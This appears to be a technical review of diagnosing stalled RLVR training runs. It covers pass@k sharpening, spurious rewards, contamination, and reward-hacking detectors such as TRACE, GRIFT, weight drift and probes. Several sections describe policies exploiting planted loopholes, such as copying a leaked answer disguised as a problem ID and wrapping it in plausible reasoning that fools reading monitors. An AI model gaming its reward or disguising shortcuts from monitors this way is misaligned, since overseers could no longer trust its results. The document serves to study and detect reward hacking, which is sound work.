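The curves cross at about 18 attempts. The policy is far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems, all of which the base model could sometimes solve.

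If the base model's and the policy's pass@k curves meet at large k without crossing, training has probably made the policy more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. If the policy's curve is still higher at the largest k tested, the policy solves problems that the base model did not solve in that many samples. But pass@k is an average, so it can stay the same when the policy gains ten problems and loses ten others. Comparing the lists of solved problems reveals such changes.

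### The dispute over sharpening

Much of the current argument started with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper used six math benchmarks to compare Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with their RLVR-trained versions, under the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

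They also tested alternative explanations. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on the stronger model's solutions, had a pass@k curve clearly above its base model's, which shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in capability when there is one. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR remains bounded by the base model. Some of their evidence is weaker, such as an analysis of only two problems showing that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses.

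Later work has reproduced the basic pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and drew 512 responses to each of 120 AIME problems. The trained model scored 8 to 10 points higher than the base model with 1 to 64 attempts per problem, but no longer led at 256 attempts (61.40% against the base model's 61.64%).

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, looked for the same trade-off in agentic tasks, where a model works through several steps using tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they gave the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-4-31B 128 attempts per task. The share of tasks that succeeded on some attempts and failed on others fell from 87.6% to 30.0% with post-training. Tasks that always succeeded rose from none to 26.0%, but tasks that always failed also rose, from 12.4% to 44.0%. To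 summarise such changes in one number, they define a model's scalability as

S(K) = average over k < K of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128 it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

A positive tax doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to solve any problems. If a policy solves 80% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, its S is zero. A base model that solves 10% of problems with one attempt and the same 80% with 128 attempts has a positive S, so the tax is positive even though both models can solve the same number of problems. The comparison also covers whole post-training pipelines, whose exact recipes are mostly undisclosed, so RLVR may not be responsible for all of the tax.

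### Evidence that training can expand what a model solves

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that sharpening comes from the usual order of training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to its intermediate checkpoints. On grade-school problems, RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions to the same questions, RL still raised pass@1, but pass@32 fell slightly. They argue that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving RL little to discover.

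This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly and their curves still crossed. Other differences between the two studies may matter. Bansal and colleagues used a small, lightly trained model with much more left to learn. They also stopped at 32 attempts, where many of Yue and colleagues' trained models would still have been ahead, and for the earliest checkpoints they report only the seeds that learned.

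A curriculum can help with problems that the policy never solves, which otherwise produce only unanimous groups. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems just inside and just outside the model's reach. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to ten of each, then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Three such rounds raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

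The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases that the base models never solved in 256 attempts. They left 350 cases unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models could solve. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced roughly as many gains as losses, so this looks like a real expansion of capability.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the result doesn't show what RL can do alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500, which suggests that many answers were cut off or that the grader missed them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish or format an answer. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), which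 reports that long, carefully controlled RL expands what a model can solve.

Chen and colleagues' run, described earlier, comes closer to testing RL alone because it used no teacher. It trained on problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts, and it raised pass@256.

### What "new" means

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a model knew before RL. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers relabelled, so that ordinary arithmetic practice would help less. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forward, solutions that worked backward, or a mixture of both, and then ran GRPO on longer problems.

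The model that could use only the forward method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and the one that could use only the backward method at about 50%. The model that could use both reached at least 95%. It initially picked between them at random, and RL trained it to use the right one for each kind of problem. Because the rewards came from exactly computed answers, a missing method explains the two plateaus much better than a faulty verifier does.

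RL also made the models better at carrying out a known method on longer problems, provided the RL problems were harder than the fine-tuning ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL produce a new method. "New capability" can therefore mean choosing better among known methods, carrying one out over more steps, or inventing one. Pass@k on longer problems can rise through better execution alone, without any new method. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, so it can't rule out invention in larger runs.

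Zhang and colleagues show that making the base model's already probable responses more likely isn't enough to reproduce RLVR's gains. They sampled from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which concentrates it on those responses, whereas RLVR favours correct responses, which can be improbable. On MATH-500, this sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain in three pairs of models, and on AIME it gave no consistent gain.

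In a more successful intervention, Zhang and colleagues had the base model write each response but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain on AIME. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So a low pass@k at large k can partly reflect lost variety, and the trained model may have learned more useful choices than its own pass@k curve shows. The combination's lead over the base model was less certain, with a 95% interval that just included zero.

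For ordinary RLVR on a well-trained base model, the evidence favours sharpening of existing capability over new capability at budgets of around 256 attempts. Most of the cases where capability expanded involved harder training problems, solutions from a teacher, or an undertrained base model. These cases suggest that RLVR can add capability, but a policy that has trained for a long time on problems its base model could already solve has probably gained little.

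### Objections to pass@k

With enough attempts, a model can get an AIME problem right by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would hit the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with more varied answers has more chances to be lucky. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses from the base model contained 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 from the trained model.

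Yue and colleagues took this problem seriously and read the reasoning behind rare successes. On the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution. On AIME the figure was 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, although six problems are very few. (A stricter version of pass@k counts a response only if its reasoning is valid.)

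On a small problem set, a change in one problem can look like sharpening. With 30 problems, solving 19 instead of 20 lowers pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which would look like sharpening if pass@1 rose at the same time. Even with 120 problems, the 6.1-point difference between Zhang and colleagues' combination and their trained model had a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0.

A base model's apparent limit depends on k, the number of attempts the researcher samples per problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will probably fail it 256 times in a row, but will almost certainly solve it within 10,000. With enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. For diagnosing a run, a sensible k is about the number of rollouts that training will generate for each problem. With 16 rollouts per visit and ten passes through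 the data, that is 160. If the base model is unlikely to produce a solution in 160 attempts, the run might never reinforce it.

**The base model's prompt.** Base models often fail because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of response is wanted. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by RL should at least beat its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, since these are easy to add. In Du and colleagues' grade-school result, such examples brought the base model almost level with the trained one.

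### Random rewards

Some gains don't require the reward to depend on correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The first rewarded any response containing a boxed expression. The second rewarded only answers that matched a wrong reference answer. The third ignored the response and assigned 1 or 0 by coin toss.

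| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Anything in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

A reward that is no more accurate than a coin toss has a Youden's index J of zero. With such a reward, Rad and colleagues' Python runs barely improved, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points.

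The result depends strongly on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, while correct rewards could still improve them. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a training method only on Qwen models, which many studies had done.

Their main explanation is a habit the model already had. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% in responses with code and 28.0% in those without. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually rose to 95.6%. If the problems on which the model switched to code were of average difficulty, the switch would add about 10 percentage points to accuracy (0.306 × 32.9), roughly half of the gain.

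Direct tests support this account. Forcing the untrained model to begin by saying that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. The wrong-answer reward still worked on MATH-500 without Python, however, so it must also bring out other helpful habits. For example, the model may have repeated itself less often.

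### Why random rewards can have an effect

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping explains why random rewards can push the model toward a good habit. Suppose clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the upper limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising, but does stop it from falling below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 has limits at 0.12 and 0.08, and both can apply. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel, and on average they favour tokens that were already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and results from different seeds rose or fell by chance.

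Other researchers dispute this. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training under random rewards mostly changes the policy's entropy. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports an argument that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and that stronger models gain because random rewards harm them less. In this account, when most responses are correct, fewer wrong ones can be rewarded by chance.

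Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the responses alone could explain the effect. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to a more focused mixture of data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the training data and rewards were identical, the difference had to come from the models.

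The gains also depended on the prompt's instruction to solve a math problem. A slightly later checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, reached as much as 68.5% after random-reward training on questions made of random tokens when the prompt kept that instruction, but never got above 23% without it. Mao and colleagues conclude that the prompt brings out a skill the model already has, and that some random updates happen to make it easier to use.

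The 68.5% is from the best of 32 runs, and identifying that run requires marking answers. The averages are much lower, and they are better evidence of what random rewards do.

### Contamination, and tests on fresh and altered problems

If a benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data, RLVR could raise the score by making remembered answers easier to retrieve. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and wrong rewards trigger this kind of recall in Qwen2.5 models.

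*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, tested whether models could complete MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems, but they don't show how much of the gain under random rewards came from recall. Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems, so contamination can't explain every case.

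Anyone with a suspicious plateau can run similar tests:

- **Fresh problems.** Use problems published after the model's training data ends. AIME 2025 was fresh for the models in Shao and colleagues' study. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.
- **Generated problems.** A program can create new problems and compute their answers. These can't be in the pretraining data word for word, although the problem type can be.
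- **Changed numbers.** Keep the problem's structure, change its values and recompute the answer. A model that has memorised the answer will fail, while one that has learned the method should still succeed.
- **Changed wording.** Keep the mathematics and tell a different story. This can reveal dependence on familiar phrasing.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in a problem, which is evidence against simple recall of answers. When they changed the story, the model stopped writing Python. They suspect that it had seen many similar problems with code solutions in pretraining. A model can therefore pass the changed-numbers test and still depend on a memorised template.

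Scores on original and altered problems aren't directly comparable, because the altered ones may be harder. Awkward numbers alone can lower accuracy, so it is better to compare the gains from training. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% on the original problems but only from 45% to 50% on the altered ones. The initial five-point gap may just reflect difficulty, but 20 points of the 25-point gain didn't carry over. One would expect this if training had mainly improved recall, though the altered problems should first be checked for mistakes.

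### What this means for a plateau

If much of the early rise came from recall or from drawing out an existing habit, the plateau may only mean that this process has ended, not that something went wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from using Python more often could not continue once it used Python in every response.

The size of a rise can also be misleading. In Shao and colleagues' runs, correct rewards added 29 points on MATH-500, but random rewards could add about 21, and a single forced opening sentence could add 15. These gains overlap, so subtracting them doesn't show how much the model learned. Still, a 20-point rise with this model is poor evidence that it learned new mathematics. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a control. For a stalled run, it takes less compute to try a comparison with a well-prompted base model first.

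The correct-reward run showed signs of a gain beyond increased Python use. Its use of Python rose quickly, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This pattern didn't appear with the random or wrong rewards.

The tests so far suggest the following patterns, with accuracy as a strong checker would score it:

| Explanation | One-attempt accuracy | pass@k at large k | Fresh and altered problems | Accepted errors |
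|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Flat or falling while reward rises | Flat or falling | No gain here either | Growing share |
| Sharpening | Rises, then levels off | About the same as the base model's, or lower | Gains mostly carry over | Low and steady |
| Recall | Rises on old benchmarks, then levels off | Base model may already score highly on old benchmarks | Little gain | Low and steady |
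| New capability | Rises | Above the base model's | Gains carry over | Low and steady |

The last row needs the most checking. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and the problem will then look newly solvable if the policy succeeds. The base model should get a new, larger set of attempts on these problems, and someone should read a few of the policy's solutions.

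It also helps to test the base model and the policy at the start and end of the plateau. Comparing the final policy with the base model alone covers the entire run and may reveal little about the plateau. If pass@1 is flat between the two plateau checkpoints while pass@256 rises on fresh problems, the policy is probably still learning to solve problems that it can't yet solve reliably. If pass@256 falls while pass@1 stays flat, further training is reducing the policy's variety without improving its accuracy.

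## Finding shortcuts behind correct final answers

An audit of final answers can't rule out reward hacking, because it can't distinguish a policy that solves problems from one that gets the right answers some other way. Suppose a data-processing mistake puts each training problem's answer in the prompt, where it looks like an ID number. A policy that copies the number earns full reward, and a strong checker marks every answer correct. Accuracy on held-out problems, which have no such number, stays flat. A policy that memorises the training answers produces the same measurements.

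Grading the reasoning is the most direct way to find such a shortcut, but it is slow and depends on a good judge. Several newer detectors use other signs instead, such as how early in its reasoning a policy can give the answer.

### Pass@k with valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-pass@k. It uses the same formula but counts a response as correct only if the final answer is correct and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that leads up to the answer, is valid. If two of 64 responses have correct answers and one of those two has a valid derivation, pass@16 is 0.44 and CoT-pass@16 is 0.25.

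The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. It received the problem and the solution, listed any errors or missing steps, and answered yes or no. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution and reported results under three rules, which required at least one yes, a majority, or all three. If the judge passed a flawed solution 20% of the time and its errors were independent across runs, the strictest rule would accept 0.8% of flawed solutions and the most lenient would accept 49%. Repeated verdicts from one model with one prompt probably share errors, though, so the strictest rule would likely accept more than 0.8%.

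They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 math problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it as k increased, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Some of the base model's successes were plainly lucky. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it assumed that the rhombus was a square, put the centre in the wrong place, and still got the correct answer, 480.

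The advantage didn't appear on every benchmark or model. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could already solve most problems with valid reasoning, given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also gained nothing at large k from RLVR on math, even when only answers with valid reasoning counted.

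The AIME result also fits poorly with a small manual check in which Yue and colleagues found at least one valid solution for most of the hard AIME problems they covered. Lucky answers can explain some crossings of pass@k curves, but nobody yet knows how many.

### Why answer rewards usually favour valid reasoning

A reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that it never examines. Let v be the share of responses with valid reasoning, and let c_v and c_f be the chances that valid and flawed reasoning lead to a correct answer. Wen and colleagues show that, in large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

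valid reasoning: (1 − v)(c_v − c_f)/σ

flawed reasoning: −v(c_v − c_f)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With v = 0.3, c_v = 0.9 and c_f = 0.1, valid reasoning gets +1.18 on average and flawed reasoning gets −0.51, so training makes valid reasoning more common.

Training makes valid reasoning more common only if c_v, the rate at which valid reasoning reaches the correct answer, is higher than c_f, the rate for flawed reasoning. If a leaked answer lets a policy skip the work and be right 99% of the time, c_f can exceed c_v, and training then makes valid reasoning rarer. Because c_f is an average over all flawed reasoning, even when it is low, one particular shortcut may succeed often enough for training to reinforce it.

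The pressure also disappears once every answer is right. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and looked at training problems that the policy had come to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the median share of correct answers with valid reasoning was only about 0.7. If the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, that is a hacked share of about 30%, and GRPO can hardly reduce it because nearly all the groups are unanimous. But the share of valid reasoning had been rising throughout the run, so these flaws look like leftovers that training failed to remove, not a spreading exploit. (Rahman and colleagues' fast-saturating Llama models also supported fewer of their correct answers on math than the Qwen models did.)

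One of their tests doesn't depend on the judge's ratings. They fine-tuned the base model on solutions from successive stages of RLVR and measured the results on AIME. Training on solutions from later stages generally led to higher scores, even when the judge had marked those solutions as flawed. This is good evidence that the reasoning improved, and it suggests that many "flawed" solutions contain mostly sound work.

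### Miracle Steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a less encouraging account in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps, rewarding only correct final answers. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then read the trained model's responses and sorted the flaws in the reasoning behind correct answers into six types.

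| Flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a necessary condition | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Generalises from a few cases | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule |
| Miracle Step | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets −827, then writes the correct 73 |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Takes a triangle to be equilateral |
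| Error that doesn't reach the answer | 15 | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for \|x\| |

A Miracle Step is the most suspicious flaw because the correct value appears without any derivation. To find out where the value might come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws.

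Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in pretraining. That is plausible, since 64 random guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME problem only about 6% of the time. But a model can also narrow down an answer without remembering it, and there were few Miracle Steps. They call the link to memorisation correlational.

They then replaced the answer reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to apply the schemes. A second policy trained on its scores. Verified pass@k, like CoT-pass@k, requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, and Gemini judged it. The results on AIME 2024 were:

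| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |

For more than half of the problems that the answer-trained model got right at least once, Gemini accepted none of its solutions. On 30 problems, the verified gain is from 8 to about 19.

The rubric reward also raised ordinary pass@1024 by 26 points, so it did more than filter out lucky answers. It gives partial credit for incomplete solutions and carries information from a much stronger teacher model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of the teacher.

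Rubric training may have changed the type of flaw more than the overall rate. By Gemini's count, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't reach the answer rose from 67 to 118. The count excluded solutions with a perfect rubric score, which the reward could not have improved. Among human-labelled responses, 38% of the answer-trained model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, against 33% for the rubric-trained model. The samples of 403 and 457 responses are too small to show that the difference is real.

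### What judge errors do to these scores

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with the annotators' on 859 solutions with correct final answers. Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that annotators considered valid (17%) and passed 9 of the 304 they considered flawed (3%). About a quarter of the solutions Gemini rejected were therefore valid by the annotators' judgment, although Mang and colleagues describe the result as "very few spurious accusations". Gemini rejected valid solutions from the two models at almost the same rate, so bias towards the rubric model is unlikely to explain that model's lead.

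With one attempt per problem, wrong rejections matter most and would lower a verified score by about a sixth. With many attempts, wrong approvals matter more, because the judge will usually accept at least one valid solution from a model that can solve the problem. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 2% of its responses and never by valid reasoning. In 1,024 attempts, it will produce about 20 of these flawed solutions. If the judge passes each with a 3% chance, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes and the problem counts as solved. Verified scores at very large k are therefore probably too high for models that guess a lot. Wen and colleagues read difficult cases in which the judge had rejected all of the rare correct answers, which can reveal wrong rejections but not wrong approvals.

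The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues found that a trained model reasoned better than its base model, while Mang and colleagues compared two rewards and found that the answer reward left many flaws. Both findings can be true, and the studies' results roughly agree that about a third of a trained model's correct answers can have flawed reasoning. The models differ in size by a factor of eight, and the studies' standards also differ. Gemini's instructions listed all six types of flaw, so a solution failed for not checking that x isn't zero, just as it did for leaving an answer unexplained.

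For diagnosing a plateau, an unexplained answer matters much more than a missing condition, since an increase in missing conditions may only mean that the policy has started to write shorter solutions. It makes sense to record the type of flaw, use the same judge on early and late checkpoints, and compare how often each type appears among correct answers to the same problems. If unexplained answers become more common on training problems but not on held-out ones, the policy has probably found a shortcut.

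### How early can the policy answer?

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that taking a shortcut requires less reasoning than solving the problem. Their detector, TRACE, cuts off a response's reasoning at several points and makes the policy answer immediately from what is left. In math, the policy answers five times at each cut, and the training verifier grades the answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of acceptance rate against the fraction of reasoning kept.

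Suppose the cuts keep 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest response might have acceptance rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100%, for a score of 0.30. A response from a policy that copies a leaked answer might have 80%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100%, for a score of 0.95. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the policy before RL.

To test a method for detecting shortcuts, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in math training. One put the correct answer before the problem, disguised as a problem ID. The other made the verifier accept any negative number. An ordinary audit would catch the second exploit because the answers are wrong. To confirm that a policy was using the ID, they replaced it with a wrong number and checked whether the policy then failed.

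Many of the hacked responses looked like genuine solutions. A policy would start a calculation, get a wrong value, then "correct" it to match the ID. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that monitored the reasoning often missed this. When it monitored a 3-billion-parameter policy, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) levelled off near 0.7, while TRACE's came close to 1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training problems had a leaked answer. On programming tasks with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

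They also used TRACE to look for the loophole itself. They divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, and the model identified the problem IDs. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so this is weak evidence that the method would uncover an unknown loophole.

TRACE can raise false alarms when the task or the policy's habits change. If answers are easy to guess, as in multiple-choice questions, early answers earn reward without any planted shortcut. A policy that keeps writing after it has effectively finished also gets a high TRACE score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on clean problems and correcting for it. Memorised training problems should also raise the score. The recall test in the Miracle Steps study shows how much a math model can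 sometimes answer without reasoning.

The detector can also miss hacks. Its threshold is too high if the initial policy already uses the shortcut, and it has nothing to cut if a policy stops writing reasoning, as a 1.5-billion-parameter policy did on programming tasks. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high scores in training would teach a policy to delay its shortcut until the end of the reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

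### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to identify shortcuts from the change that each response would make to the policy's weights. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Choose the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most.
2. Attach a small set of extra weights to those layers, and calculate the gradient that would make the response more likely.
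3. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length one. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacking.

Every response then gets a score based on its distance from the two centres. Only the inspection in step 5 requires someone to judge reasoning. In the experiments, strong language models did this instead of a human expert.

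The math test used the leaked problem ID again, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stalled. At the end of training, the policy got 67.9% of test problems right when the ID gave the answer. Only 5.7% of its responses stayed correct whether the ID was right or wrong, compared with 48.4% for a policy trained without leaked answers. The 5.7% measures how strongly the policy followed the ID, so it may understate how well the policy could do with no ID in the prompt.

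GRIFT detected hacking at the earliest checkpoints, where TRACE's F1 score was at most 0.53 and a reading monitor's was at most 0.43. On programming tasks with leaked solutions, GRIFT scored about 0.8, TRACE 0.6 and the monitor 0.1. Response length and similar surface features didn't separate hacked responses from honest ones, so GRIFT's fingerprints must have captured something else.

They also tested a shortcut that nobody had planted, in which a policy picks the right option on multiple-choice logic questions after faulty reasoning. The gap between training and test accuracy again widened. Judged against GPT-5's assessment of the reasoning, GRIFT scored about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the monitor. However, the policy had only 1,000 training questions, so memorisation may explain part of the accuracy gap.

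GRIFT can be less reliable at a late plateau, when most responses may already be hacked. Its F1 score fell once the hacked share passed 90%, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size and started to split the hacked responses between them. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that early detection is more useful. That is reasonable for someone watching a run from the start, but someone who inherits a stalled run should apply GRIFT to saved checkpoints from before the plateau. GRIFT could also have trouble if only 1% of responses are hacked, because the two clusters may well separate algebra from geometry instead of hacked responses from the rest.

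### Drift in the weight updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, look at the whole policy instead of single responses. At step t, the total change in a weight matrix is

ΔW_t = W_t − W_0

A singular value decomposition breaks this change into directions and ranks them by size. Deng and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the largest direction at step 20 and the largest at step 80, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

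They again used the leaked problem ID and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a run without leaked answers, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The gap remained when they compared the five largest directions.

They then restricted the policy's updates to directions learned in a short supervised warm-up on clean data. After two passes through the training problems, ordinary RL had a true reward of zero on prompts without the leak, while the restricted runs kept 0.51 to 0.53. This supports a link between update direction and hacking. But the restriction may simply make anything new harder to learn, including the shortcut.

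Drift would be hard to use as an alarm on an ordinary run. It requires a clean run for comparison, and a change in the data or the learning rate might also change the direction of the updates. The hacking run's reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so the comparison between steps 20 and 80 spanned the switch to copying. A policy that hacked from the beginning might show a steady update direction.

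Late in a long run, the signal could be faint because ΔW includes every weight change since the start of training. If the accumulated change has size 10 and a new exploit adds 2 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between ΔW before and after the exploit is still 0.98. Measuring the change between recent checkpoints might work better, but Deng and colleagues didn't test that. They call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one planted loophole.

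### Linear probes

The hope behind linear probes is that hacking leaves a trace in the policy's activations even when the text looks fine.

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO to evaluate arithmetic expressions from left to right. A bug planted in the checker made it also accept the value that results from treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the policy never produced that value, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then put the wrong value in the prompt as a "previous attempt", added a worked example that copied it, and made the expressions longer. Within about five training steps, true accuracy fell from 64% to zero, and every response copied the wrong value.

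The probe distinguished these hacked responses from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998 on prompts it hadn't seen. AUC is the chance that a random hacked response gets a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. But checking whether the answer matched the value in the prompt classified every response correctly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the policy had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

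The researcher next tried to create a hack that would be harder to spot. The checker now required at least four lines of working but never checked them, so a policy could earn reward by inventing steps and then copying the value. The policy didn't adopt this hack, and the hack rate reached 6% once and otherwise stayed at zero, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Genuine working was already common and earned the same reward, and the policy rarely or never sampled invented steps.

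Disguised hacks can still emerge in math. In the TRACE experiments, policies that copied problem IDs wrote plausible reasoning around the copied number, which was the correct answer. Those policies were larger than the one in the arithmetic experiment, which used one tiny model, one artificial task and single runs. The exploit in the arithmetic experiment also gave wrong answers, which recomputing the expression would catch. A probe could be more useful when the answer is right and only the method is wrong.

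Even there, a probe may not be the best choice. Wang, Pham and colleagues used labelled examples of hacking to train a linear classifier on activations from the same layers that GRIFT uses. On the leaked-ID problems, the classifier did worse than the fingerprints at most checkpoints.

### What each detector has to assume

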